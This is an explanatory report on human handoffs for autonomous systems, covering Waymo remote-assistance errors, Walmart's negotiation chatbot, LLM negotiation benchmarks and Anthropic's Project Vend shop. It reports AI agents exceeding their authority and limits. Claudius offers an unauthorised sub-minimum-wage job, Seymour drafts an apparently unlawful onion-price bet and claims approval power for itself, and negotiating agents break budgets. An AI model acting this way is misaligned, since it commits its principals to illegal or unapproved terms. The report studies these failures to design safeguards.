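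Whether this is safe depends on how often the confirmations prevented a mistake, which Waymo hasn't disclosed. The 7,000 crossings are weak evidence that the cars can handle the hardest junctions alone, because the total includes crossings that a person confirmed, presumably at the junctions that were hardest to read. If the software misjudges some type of junction, every car in the fleet will make the same mistake.

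Police directing traffic are one likely source of trouble. Officers took over some junctions during the blackout, and cars could no longer treat the dark signals there as four-way stops. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its whole fleet because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recall doesn't show that the change after the blackout caused the defect, but it is a reason for cars to keep sending questions to remote staff when an officer is in the junction, even if they no longer send them about the signal.

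Someone also has to decide whether the cars should be on the road at all. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars ran into trouble. A remote worker who answers one car's question about one junction can't make that decision and may not realise that it needs making. The length of the queue could trigger an alert to the head of operations. In the invented example, a car that asks two minutes after the power fails already faces a wait of more than two minutes, so an alert at that point would come long before hundreds of cars had stopped.

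A car also needs somewhere safe to wait. An office agent can usually stop and ask without much harm, but a car that stops in a junction blocks traffic. According to Smith, a car arguably doesn't deserve the industry's "level 4" label, meaning it can reach safety without a person's help, if it simply pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver wouldn't. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a stricter rule for driverless trucks, under which a truck that gets no answer, for whatever reason, should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars are supposed to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection, but a car in a long queue for remote staff may still be connected.

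More staff and shorter queues won't solve every unfamiliar situation. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car making a U-turn stopped sideways across a road in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, climbed in, and drove it into a parking garage. Waymo says this took less than three minutes, but the ambulance looked for another route in the meantime. The officer reached Waymo quickly, but the car still needed someone at the scene to drive it.

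Since July 2026, California law has dealt with part of the communication problem by requiring operators to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Waymo said in March that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it wouldn't tell the city how many people it had added or how many cars each one covers.

### The school bus in Austin

The most detailed account of a wrong answer is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It describes an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals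 and remain stopped.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four before the Waymo car moved and one behind it. Nobody was hurt.

The board hasn't yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report doesn't describe what the worker saw, how long they looked, or why they answered "No". Waymo's tools can show live video and rewind it, but this worker may not have had a clear view of the stop arms or used the rewind. The bus was on the far side of the road, at least one lane away from the car, and vehicles passing in that lane may have briefly hidden it. A worker who saw traffic flowing past might also have assumed that the bus wasn't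 loading. Both explanations are guesses. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) says the car had stopped behind the bus, which would have given the worker a different view, but according to the board, the car and the bus faced opposite directions.

In his report, Markey asks whether the worker held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The worker was in Michigan, so the concern about staff abroad doesn't apply. A slow connection is an unlikely cause, since the usual delay from an American office is 150 milliseconds and the car had already stopped for the bus.

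Markey's report is more convincing when it says the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's car could presumably still have braked for a child who ran into the road, because its sensors would have detected the child. But it had sent a person a question about whether the signals were active, and it relied on the answer. Being able to reject advice protects people only when the car has other evidence that the advice is wrong and gives that evidence enough weight.

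### A question that can release the car

The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus, that it was a school bus with its lights off, or perhaps that the worker couldn't see any lights. In its account, the board doesn't say whether the worker could have answered "I can't tell". If "Yes" and "No" were the only choices, a worker with a poor view had to guess.

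The wording also left out what would follow. Endsley's account of situation awareness ends with projecting what will happen next, and nothing in the question said that "No" would send the car past the bus. A worker might take it for a labelling task, like checking whether a car is clean. A better version would be:

> The car has stopped for what looks like a school bus. If you answer "Clear", it will drive past. Are the red lights off and all the stop arms folded? Clear / Not clear / Can't tell

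The software should show the question alongside the last few seconds of video from the camera with the best view of the bus. It should probably show the car's own estimate only after the worker has answered, because a worker who already sees "not a school bus" may stop examining the video. If the worker and the car disagree, the software can then send the question to a second person.

Only "no" was dangerous, because it released the car. "Yes" would have kept the car where it was, and silence should do the same. In most of the reviews described so far, the person's job was to stop a bad action. Here the car was already doing the right thing, and the person could only leave it alone or make things worse.

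An example with invented numbers shows how accurate the answer has to be. Suppose the car asks this question 400 times, and the bus is loading in half of the cases. Staff wrongly answer "No" for one of the 200 loading buses, and each needless wait costs $1. By asking, the company saves $200 by avoiding 200 needless waits, but the car drives past one loading bus. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if driving past a loading bus costs less than $200. The Austin school district's tickets for it were $300 each, before counting any risk to a child, so in this example staff who are right about 99.5% of loading buses aren't accurate enough to release the car.

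The car could instead wait until the bus folds in its stop arms or drives off, and ask only if nothing has changed after a few minutes. It still needs some way to ask, because a bus that has broken down with its lights flashing could block a street all morning. At that point a wait costs far more than $1, and a second worker could confirm the first one's answer. If the two made mistakes independently, they would both wrongly release the car for only one loading bus in 40,000. In practice they would both be wrong more often, because a stop arm that one worker can't easily see in the video is hard for the other to see too.

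The way Waymo manages its remote staff may not encourage them to look twice before answering. According to McNamara's letter, the company measures workers by correctness and handling time, and immediately decertifies anyone who makes a mistake until they have retrained. Handling time is a sensible measure for a question about a dirty seat, but it rewards workers for not rewinding the video when their answer can release a car past a school bus. Decertification removes a careless worker but doesn't change the prompt that the next worker will get.

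### Recalls and investigations up to November 2026

Before the January incident, Waymo had already recalled its cars for passing school buses. It filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, in December 2025. The report covers 3,067 cars and attributes the problem to an August 2025 software release, after which a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. The report doesn't mention remote staff.

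So Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses for at least two reasons. Before the update, the software could decide on its own to start driving again, and in January a car started driving again after a remote worker answered its question. A car that no longer concludes it's in the way may be more likely to stay stopped and ask, so the update may have passed more of these decisions to remote staff. Waymo could check this in its logs, which record every exchange between a car and a worker.

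On 6 November 2026, the regulator opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo had finished the update. The regulator will investigate their causes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, and that the regulator has kept its own total confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

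According to the NTSB, a remote worker answered a question just before the violation on 12 January. It isn't publicly known whether anyone at Waymo answered a question in the other incidents after the update. If remote staff were involved in many of them, another software update that only changes how the car drives won't be enough.

Waymo also had trouble on freeways that month. Rivers reports from the recall documents that its cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. One car drove onto the shoulder, trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California's regulator banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated incursions into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide, including in Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations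 of its self-driving cars after California ban*). At the end of November it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals.

The regulator didn't mention remote staff when explaining the ban, and it isn't clear whether any of the cars requested help before entering the closed lanes. In 2024, Waymo gave a closed lane with unusual cones as an example of when a car might request help. If the cars didn't send a request, a better prompt and a shorter queue would have made no difference. Barring the cars from driving autonomously on freeways works even when a car doesn't detect that it needs help.

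## Walmart: supplier negotiations left to software and those kept by buyers

Walmart lets software negotiate with many of its smaller suppliers and leaves the most important ones to human buyers. It assigns suppliers before negotiations begin, so it doesn't have to rely on the software to detect when a human should take over. The software, made by Pactum, is a chatbot that bargains with suppliers by text. The version Walmart first tried in 2021 followed fixed rules and was much simpler than today's AI agents, so the early results are better evidence of which negotiations a company can hand over than of how well current agents bargain.

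Companies normally negotiate only with their major suppliers, which typically make up 20% of suppliers but 80% of spending, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. Without software, the rest get a standard contract that nobody negotiates, because a buyer's time would cost more than the likely saving.

*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a 2022 Harvard Business Review article by Remko van Hoek, Michael DeWitt and colleagues, describes a pilot in Canada with 89 suppliers of goods that stores use, such as shopping carts, rather than sell. Two of the four authors were Walmart managers. Walmart hoped to reach agreement with 20% of the suppliers. The software reached agreement with 64%, in 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on those contracts and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. If the 89 contracts were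 of similar size, the saving was about 1% of Walmart's total spending on them.

By 2023, Walmart was using the chatbot in several countries and with mid-sized suppliers, and MIT Sloan Management Review reported average savings of 7% to 10%. The software may have improved since the earlier figure, but the later one also covers different suppliers. In follow-up surveys, 83% of suppliers liked being able to make a counteroffer. Most small suppliers had never been able to negotiate with Walmart before, so their approval doesn't show that a supplier used to phoning a buyer would welcome a chatbot. Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a teaching case on Walmart and the Danish shipping company Maersk, mentions difficulties maintaining supplier relationships.

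### One negotiation

Suppose a retailer pays a small company $80,000 a year to repair shopping carts. Before the software contacts the company, the buyer and the head of store operations decide which terms the software may trade and within what limits.

| Term | Current contract | The software may accept | Goes back to the buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $80,000 a year | A discount of 1% or more | A price rise |
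| Payment | After 30 days | After 10 to 60 days | Payment in advance |
| Termination | The retailer can leave at any time | Up to 60 days' notice | Longer notice, or a minimum order |

The buyer then leaves the negotiation to the software, which offers a person at the repair company payment after 10 days instead of 30 in return for a 2% discount. The repair company counters with 1%. Paying 20 days sooner costs the retailer $263 a year at 6% interest and saves the repair company $877, because it borrows at 20%. The 1% discount costs the repair company $800, so the retailer is $537 better off, the repair company is $77 better off, and the software can accept the counteroffer.

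If the repair company wants to raise its price, or will agree only if it also gets the cart-cleaning contract, the software returns the case to the buyer. Pactum's *Capture savings* describes the same arrangement. The customer sets the rules and thresholds before launch, can vary them by region or type of purchase, and receives any case that falls outside them. The software shouldn't improvise a response to an unexpected request, because the company using it may be liable for what it promises.

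The choice between cheaper repairs and keeping cash for longer matters financially across thousands of suppliers. A buyer still makes it, but only once and in advance, by deciding what each day of earlier payment is worth. The software therefore doesn't need approval for each deal, unlike the agent facing the $90,000 air-freight bill. The buyer can also take a week over the decision instead of answering 2,000 approval prompts.

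The buyer should also cap the total number of concessions of each kind, because limits on individual contracts don't stop concessions from adding up. A chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once. If it agrees to 60 days' notice in 2,000 contracts worth $80,000 a year each, the retailer can no longer immediately cancel about $26 million of spending. Every contract is within its limits, but the finance director would probably want to know about that commitment before a recession.

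### How far companies had gone by 2026

In July 2026, companies were still working out how much authority to give negotiating agents, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Pactum lists more than 50 large companies as customers, including Walmart and Honeywell, with combined spending of $55 billion. Walmart uses Pactum's agents at scale to negotiate payment terms and discounts, Procurement Magazine (2026) reports. In *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, supply-chain researchers Revilla and Saenz describe Walmart's negotiations over restocking low-margin, frequently bought items as fully autonomous within guardrails.

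Even the companies that sell or promote this software leave the largest contracts to people. An otherwise enthusiastic article about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026) says that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human judgement. Vladimir Keil, who runs the purchasing-software company Lio, says that customers start by approving each move an agent makes in negotiations worth $10,000 or $20,000, then gradually raise the limit, sometimes to hundreds of thousands. 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, also reports that Lio keeps engineers involved in long-term contracts worth hundreds of millions, where the software advises the human negotiator. If a supplier demands 10% more because oil has risen by 10%, the software shows that oil-based materials make up only 30% of the part, which would justify an increase of about 3%.

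Maersk divides the work differently. For inland transport, its staff choose a supplier for each region in advance, and the chatbot negotiates and settles the terms when Maersk needs a delivery.

Keil also argues that even an imperfect agent carries almost no risk on small purchases, because a poor negotiation is better than none. That is true if the software can't make the existing terms worse and the company could easily replace the supplier, but some small suppliers are very hard to replace.

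### Sorting suppliers by risk as well as money

Peter Kraljic, a consultant at McKinsey, offered a way to find those suppliers in *Purchasing Must Become Supply Management* (1983). His matrix sorts purchases by how much they affect profit and how risky their supply is. Supply is risky if few companies make the item, or if switching would take a long time. The matrix has four categories, which Kraljic called non-critical, leverage, bottleneck and strategic.

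The linen supplier from the earlier examples, which rents sheets and towels to hotels, might sort four of its own suppliers like this.

| What it buys | Yearly spending | Other sources | Category | Who negotiates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationery | $15,000 | Dozens | Non-critical | Software, within limits |
| Plain cotton sheets | $4 million | Eight mills | Leverage | Software runs an auction that a buyer designs |
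| Seals for its washing machines | $24,000 | None | Bottleneck | A buyer |
| Patterned linen for its largest hotel chain | $2 million | One, after a year of testing | Strategic | The purchasing director |

Buying the sheets is fairly safe to automate, because eight mills want the business and a buyer can check the quality beforehand. Buying the seals isn't safe to automate, because the company can't wash anything without them. A $50,000 spending limit would get both wrong, sending the sheets and the patterned linen to a person and leaving the stationery and the seals to software. Dividing suppliers into large and small covers only one of the two dimensions in Kraljic's matrix and leaves out supply risk.

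Software can also use the matrix, since an agent can read a field marked "bottleneck" and leave that account alone. Somebody has to keep the field up to date. If seven of the eight mills close, the sheets become a strategic purchase even though the old contract hasn't changed. A supplier's category also misses some important ties, such as when the owner of a stationery supplier also runs three hotels that rent the buying company's linen.

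### Why a percentage isn't enough

American courts have struggled with a similar question in securities law, because companies must tell investors about "material" facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it applied the same standard to people buying and selling shares. For an uncertain event such as a merger, the court considered both how likely the event was and how large it would be.

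Many companies and auditors treated an error of less than 5% in a reported figure as immaterial. In 1999, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, said in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* that 5% could serve as a first screen but not as the final answer, because a small error can hide something important. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $100 million, and it reports exactly that when it really earned $98 million. The error is only 2%, but it hides a missed forecast that could lower the share price. A small error can also make a loss look like a profit, earn a manager a bonus or conceal an illegal payment. The staff also told companies to consider small errors together, since their combined effect could be material.

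An internal limit on authority determines who may commit the company to a deal, while the legal test determines what investors need to know. A board can set the limit at $50,000 and change it next month, and a clerk or a program can apply it instantly. A $24,000 contract for seals would not matter to any investor in a large company, but it should matter to the plant manager. If a company used the legal test to choose which decisions go to a person, it would send far too few.

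The regulator's method is still worth copying. A spending limit works as a first screen, and a second check can cover what the price leaves out, such as whether another supplier exists and whether the company is giving up anything besides money. Households need the second check less. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced controls that let shoppers approve each of an agent's purchases or set a spending limit, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). A spending limit covers most of what can go wrong with groceries, because a shop won't slow later deliveries to a customer who chose a cheaper product.

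### A $960 saving

Suppose the linen supplier's software negotiates with the seal maker and, after turning down three offers, wins a 4% discount worth $960 a year. The contract is well below the $50,000 limit, and every term is within the buyer's instructions. The seal maker could still deliver more slowly next month.

When a washing line stops, the seal maker's owner drives over with a replacement the same day, but the software has no record of this favour. Standard delivery takes nine days longer, and a stopped line costs $6,000 a day. If the owner feels pushed too hard on price and stops doing the favour, the next breakdown will cost an extra $54,000. The discount therefore loses money if it raises the yearly chance of one such delay by more than 1.8 percentage points.

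Nobody can precisely estimate the effect of a tense negotiation, but the purchasing director may know that the supplier's owner is proud of the firm's service and dislikes haggling, or that two larger customers are competing for its stock. A person should therefore make the decision, even though the software could do all the arithmetic.

The handoff also has to come before the first message. If the software waits until there is a deal to approve, it has already turned down three offers, and the director can refuse the discount but can't undo the irritation. A useful message would be:

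> The contract for washing-machine seals ends on 30 June. A 4% discount would save $960 a year. This supplier is our only source, and it delivered on the same day in all three breakdowns last year. Its standard delivery would have kept a line stopped for nine more days each time, at a cost of $6,000 a day. I haven't contacted the supplier. Should I ask for the discount, renew on the current terms, or leave this to you?

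With these facts, the director might see that a better deal is to pay the seal maker 20 days sooner and ask for a written promise of same-day delivery in return. Paying sooner would cost about $79 a year at 6% interest. Nothing in an instruction to find discounts would lead software to propose this trade.

### When agents bargain

Unlike Walmart's first chatbot, agents built on language models write their own messages and choose their own offers, so they can break a limit the buyer has clearly stated. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Depending on the model, buyer agents went over budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, and seller agents sold below cost in 0.31% to 7.91%.

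Those models are now old, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and the instructions forbade any deal that would lose money. In the main comparison, at least one side accepted such a deal in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between mid-tier ones and 0.0% between the strongest. When the strongest models from different companies bargained with each other, they made three loss-making deals in 1,440.

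GPT-4o-mini had the best record on budgets in the first experiment and the worst on loss-making deals in the second, at 36.2%. The difference in difficulty between the tasks probably explains much of this. Comparing a price with a budget takes one step, while a buyer in the second experiment had to work out its expected profit under uncertain demand. A company shouldn't assume that an agent that respects a spending limit can also tell whether a complicated contract is worth signing.

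Liang and Xu left out the approval steps and cost checks that companies normally add, so their figures show what the models do on their own. They consider an automatic profit check essential for weak models and recommend lighter monitoring for strong ones. Using the profit check for both would be sensible, since ordinary software can calculate the profit at almost no cost. They also suggest capping the number of rounds and passing stalled negotiations to a person.

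Bad deals within the limits are harder to catch. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models bargain over a price against a simulated opponent. Twelve reached agreement in at least 95% of the cases where a deal was possible, and broke a price limit or another hard rule in at most about 2% of all cases. But those twelve captured between 52% and 69% of the available gain, which is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take. All 13 did worse when the opponent's messages revealed its attitude, partly because friendly messages led them to concede too much.

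A high spending limit can raise the price an agent pays. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, buyers with large budgets tended to settle as soon as the price was within budget, and their discounts were up to nearly nine percentage points smaller than those of buyers with tight budgets. Some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. If an agent may spend up to $50,000, it may be better to give it a lower target and have separate software enforce the $50,000 limit.

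The choice of model also affects who gains. When copies of the same model bargained with each other in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer got an average of 40% of the joint gain with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's. The split depended even more on how patient the models were instructed to be. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could work out what the other side valued but often failed to use it, so the opening offers largely determined the result. An engineer who changes the model or edits a line of its instructions may therefore change the terms for thousands of suppliers, so whoever owns those relationships should approve changes to either one.

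An owner who sees only the finished deal may not notice that it is a poor one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, closing 186 real deals without anyone's approval. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Yet people rated the deals equally fair whichever model had represented them. An approval request for a supplier contract should therefore give the owner something to compare the deal with, such as similar suppliers' prices, the opening offers and the agent's concessions.

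None of these experiments measured whether a supplier would still do the buyer a favour a year later. Researchers could test this by running a few more rounds, then leaving the supplier's side with too little stock for all its customers and seeing whom it serves first. For now, the strongest models' near-perfect record of avoiding loss-making deals is a good reason to trust them to negotiate stationery purchases, but it doesn't show that they can be trusted to negotiate with the seal maker.

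### Habit or value?

Buyers have a reason to call a supplier strategic. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, they often reject automated negotiation because they see negotiating as their specialty and fear losing their jobs. Managers also prefer existing suppliers because switching creates work for them. In *Predicting the future of business spend, faster*, a customer story from the software vendor Coupa, Walmart manager Travis Johnson credits AI with removing "human error, inconsistency, and biases" from purchasing strategies. Johnson also co-wrote the article about the pilot.

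Some companies that relied on long relationships with suppliers have saved money by switching to auctions or automated negotiations. The Mexican food company Grupo Herdez had bought from some suppliers for 40 years or more, and saved around 8% on items such as spices and seeds when it started holding online auctions. Walker's Shortbread, a Scottish bakery that used to do business by handshake, bought 90% of its raw ingredients (by value) through automated negotiations in the first six months of 2023 and saved between 1.5% and 7%, depending on the ingredient.

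But an auction needs several capable bidders, so these savings don't show what would happen with a sole supplier. The companies also measured the savings when they signed the contracts, before a shortage could show whether the old supplier's loyalty was worth more than the 8% saved. And at Grupo Herdez, purchasing managers visited suppliers' senior leaders before the auctions to explain why the company needed them.

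The objection is probably right about many large accounts that face real competition, and wrong about suppliers that a company can't quickly replace. Even a sole supplier doesn't always need a human negotiator, though. When Maersk has no alternative supplier, it sometimes uses software to tell the supplier whether its bid is competitive, after people have agreed on a target price. That is reasonable when the terms are simple and the supplier has no special favours to withdraw.

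To distinguish valuable supplier relationships from habitual ones, Walmart requires buyers to consider automating every negotiation and to write down why if they opt out. "We've worked with them for 40 years" is a weak reason, while "They deliver seals on the same day, and nobody else makes them" is a strong one that a colleague can check against delivery records. A colleague should do the checking because the buyer benefits from keeping the account. Incentives can also push the other way. Maersk once included a minimum yearly number of auctions in each buyer's performance evaluation, and a buyer who is two short in December might well auction the seal contract to reach it.

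## Project Vend: legal questions an AI shopkeeper did not recognise

Before Walmart's software contacts a supplier, the company's buyers decide which terms it may trade. In 2025, Anthropic let an AI agent run a small shop with much looser limits. The agent was ready to agree to an onion contract that an employee said was illegal, and it offered someone work at less than the minimum wage. It didn't ask anyone first because it hadn't recognised that either decision raised a legal question.

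Anthropic ran the Project Vend experiment with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The customers were Anthropic employees, who messaged the agent on Slack and often tried to trick it. The episodes therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often it would in an ordinary shop.

### From losses to profits

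Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a first phase of about a month in which an agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and also posed as its wholesaler without the agent's knowledge. Orders therefore passed through people, but Claudius could change prices and make promises by itself.

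The shop lost money. Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost and gave employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were employees. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. A person could easily have prevented that mistake by approving each new set of payment details, since a shop's details rarely change.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius access to customer records, a web browser and the purchase cost of each item. It gave the agent no way to pay, so that it always had to check with a person before buying anything. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this phase, says loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the shop expanded to New York and London. According to The Decoder, the shop made steady weekly profits from October. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that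 made Claudius research the price and delivery time before quoting either.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour.

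Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Claude Code's classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, but Seymour discussed business strategy with Claudius in a shared channel, and the two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Approval from such an agent is a poor substitute for handing the decision to a person.

### The onion contract

A product engineer asked Claudius whether the shop would agree immediately on a price for a bulk order of onions the following January. Seymour called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop. At $0.90 a pound, for example, the shop would owe $100. Seymour also suggested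 using the same arrangement for other bulk goods.

Another employee then told the agents that the deal would break the Onion Futures Act of 1958, and Seymour cancelled it.

The Act's application to this deal is less certain than Anthropic's report suggests. The Act bans onion futures traded on an exchange or under an exchange's rules, which doesn't clearly describe a private agreement between a shop and one customer. An ordinary order for onions, with the price agreed now and delivery in January, is generally legal. But under Seymour's terms the shop would never deliver onions, so the deal was a bet on their price. Other federal rules restrict private bets on commodity prices. The employee was right to stop the deal, but a lawyer should have answered the legal question.

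The agents did not check whether any law applied. They had the terms, some supplier prices and a web browser, so they could have looked up the law. The underlying model may also have learned about the Act in training, since it is popular trivia.

None of the shop's safeguards would have helped. The check on purchases covered payments to suppliers, and the shop bought nothing in this deal. The $260 would probably have fallen below a spending limit, and the rules required approval from Seymour, who had written the terms. A list of consequential actions like OpenAI's would cover sending messages, but an agent that serves customers by message can't stop before sending each one.

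Under a suitable rule, any deal in which the amount owed depends on a later price would go to a person. Software could have checked Seymour's draft for such a term before the engineer saw it.

### The job offer

The second episode began when an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius first proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody had identified them. It then offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50.

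Another employee pointed out that the wage was too low and that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius backed off and replied, "This would need CEO approval anyway". But the CEO was Seymour, so the decision would have gone to another agent.

Holding any offer of paid work until a person with authority to hire approves it would be better than checking only the wage. Claudius could have looked up the minimum wage, but an offer of $25 an hour would have passed that check even though Claudius had no authority to make it and it wasn't clear whether the employer would be Anthropic or Andon Labs. A small shop hires so rarely that these approvals would take almost no time.

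The plan to confront the thieves needed a similar rule. If Claudius had guessed who was responsible and accused that person in a Slack channel, the company might have faced a defamation claim.

### Triggers that don't depend on legal knowledge

In both episodes, an employee happened to see the conversation and know the law. Telling the agent to ask whenever a decision might have legal consequences is not enough, because even an obedient agent won't ask about a legal question it doesn't recognise.

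One proposal in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) is to train agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often. This would help when an instruction is vague. It would have helped less with the onion contract, because the unanswered question there was whether the deal was legal. The engineer had asked for the deal, and it seemed to suit the shop.

Triggers are more reliable when they depend on features that software can detect without knowing the law, such as a signature, an offer of paid work or a price that will be settled later. These features are common in decisions with legal consequences, but many harmless decisions have them too. Kolt notes that asking a principal (the person an agent acts for) for clarification takes time and can make delegating less useful.

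Seymour's rule about financial decisions shows how much of a person's time such reviews could take. Seymour refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many, so it handled at least 900. At two minutes each, a person would have spent at least 30 hours on them, mostly deciding on small favours for snack customers.

A rule about future prices could be just as wasteful. Claudius took pre-orders for special items, so sending every price agreed before delivery to a human for review would hold up a large part of its business. Suppose a shop agrees 60 such deals a month, five of them unusual, and one of the unusual deals is unlawful every ten months. Each review costs $5, and reviews catch half of the unlawful deals.

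| Over ten months | Review every deal for later delivery | Review only unusual deals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals reviewed | 600 | 50 |
| Cost of review | $3,000 | $250 |
| Unlawful deals caught, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss per unlawful deal at which review breaks even | $6,000 | $500 |

The narrow trigger is clearly better if somebody can define "unusual" in advance. A rule about later prices, written in response to the onion case, probably won't catch the next problem, which will likely look different. The shop could instead list ordinary kinds of deal, such as a sale from the fridge, a prepaid order at a fixed price, or a refund of no more than the customer paid. Anything else would go to a person, who could add it to the list if it was likely to recur. Most of the needless handoffs would then happen in the first few weeks.

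This approach can still fail if the software classifies an unusual deal as an ordinary one. The onion contract might pass as a pre-order if the software checked only the price and the delivery month. The shop could reduce this risk by issuing order numbers only for ordinary deals and telling customers that nothing is agreed without an order number.

The reviewer also has to spot the legal problem, and most office managers have never heard of the Onion Futures Act. They would probably approve a request for "an innovative price-lock contract". The agent would do better to write, "If onions cost more than 65 cents a pound in January, we pay the customer the difference. We don't supply any onions." A manager who reads that may realise that the shop is about to make a bet, and call a lawyer. The agent could also be required to search for relevant laws before it sends the request, as it already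 had to research prices.

Finally, the owner's name should be in a setting that the agent can't change, so that decisions go to the right person. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, employees persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had backed one suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the shop's actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in. If Claudius had been choosing where to send legal questions, it might have sent them to Mihir.

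### When a company has to honour what its software says

Project Vend's customers were colleagues at Anthropic who could take a cancelled onion deal lightly. An outside customer may insist on what the software promised, as one did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's bereavement travel page, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, bought two flights and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

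The tribunal found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its statements were accurate, and Moffatt reasonably relied on them and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

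The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. (The individual fares and taxes in the decision actually imply damages of 670.88, so two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

The case has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision, and Sookman (2024) describes it as an incremental development of the law on automated tools. Air Canada also filed very little evidence. It didn't explain how the chatbot worked, so the software may have been much simpler than an AI agent, and it didn't supply the contract terms it relied on. An airline that supplied its terms might have a better defence.

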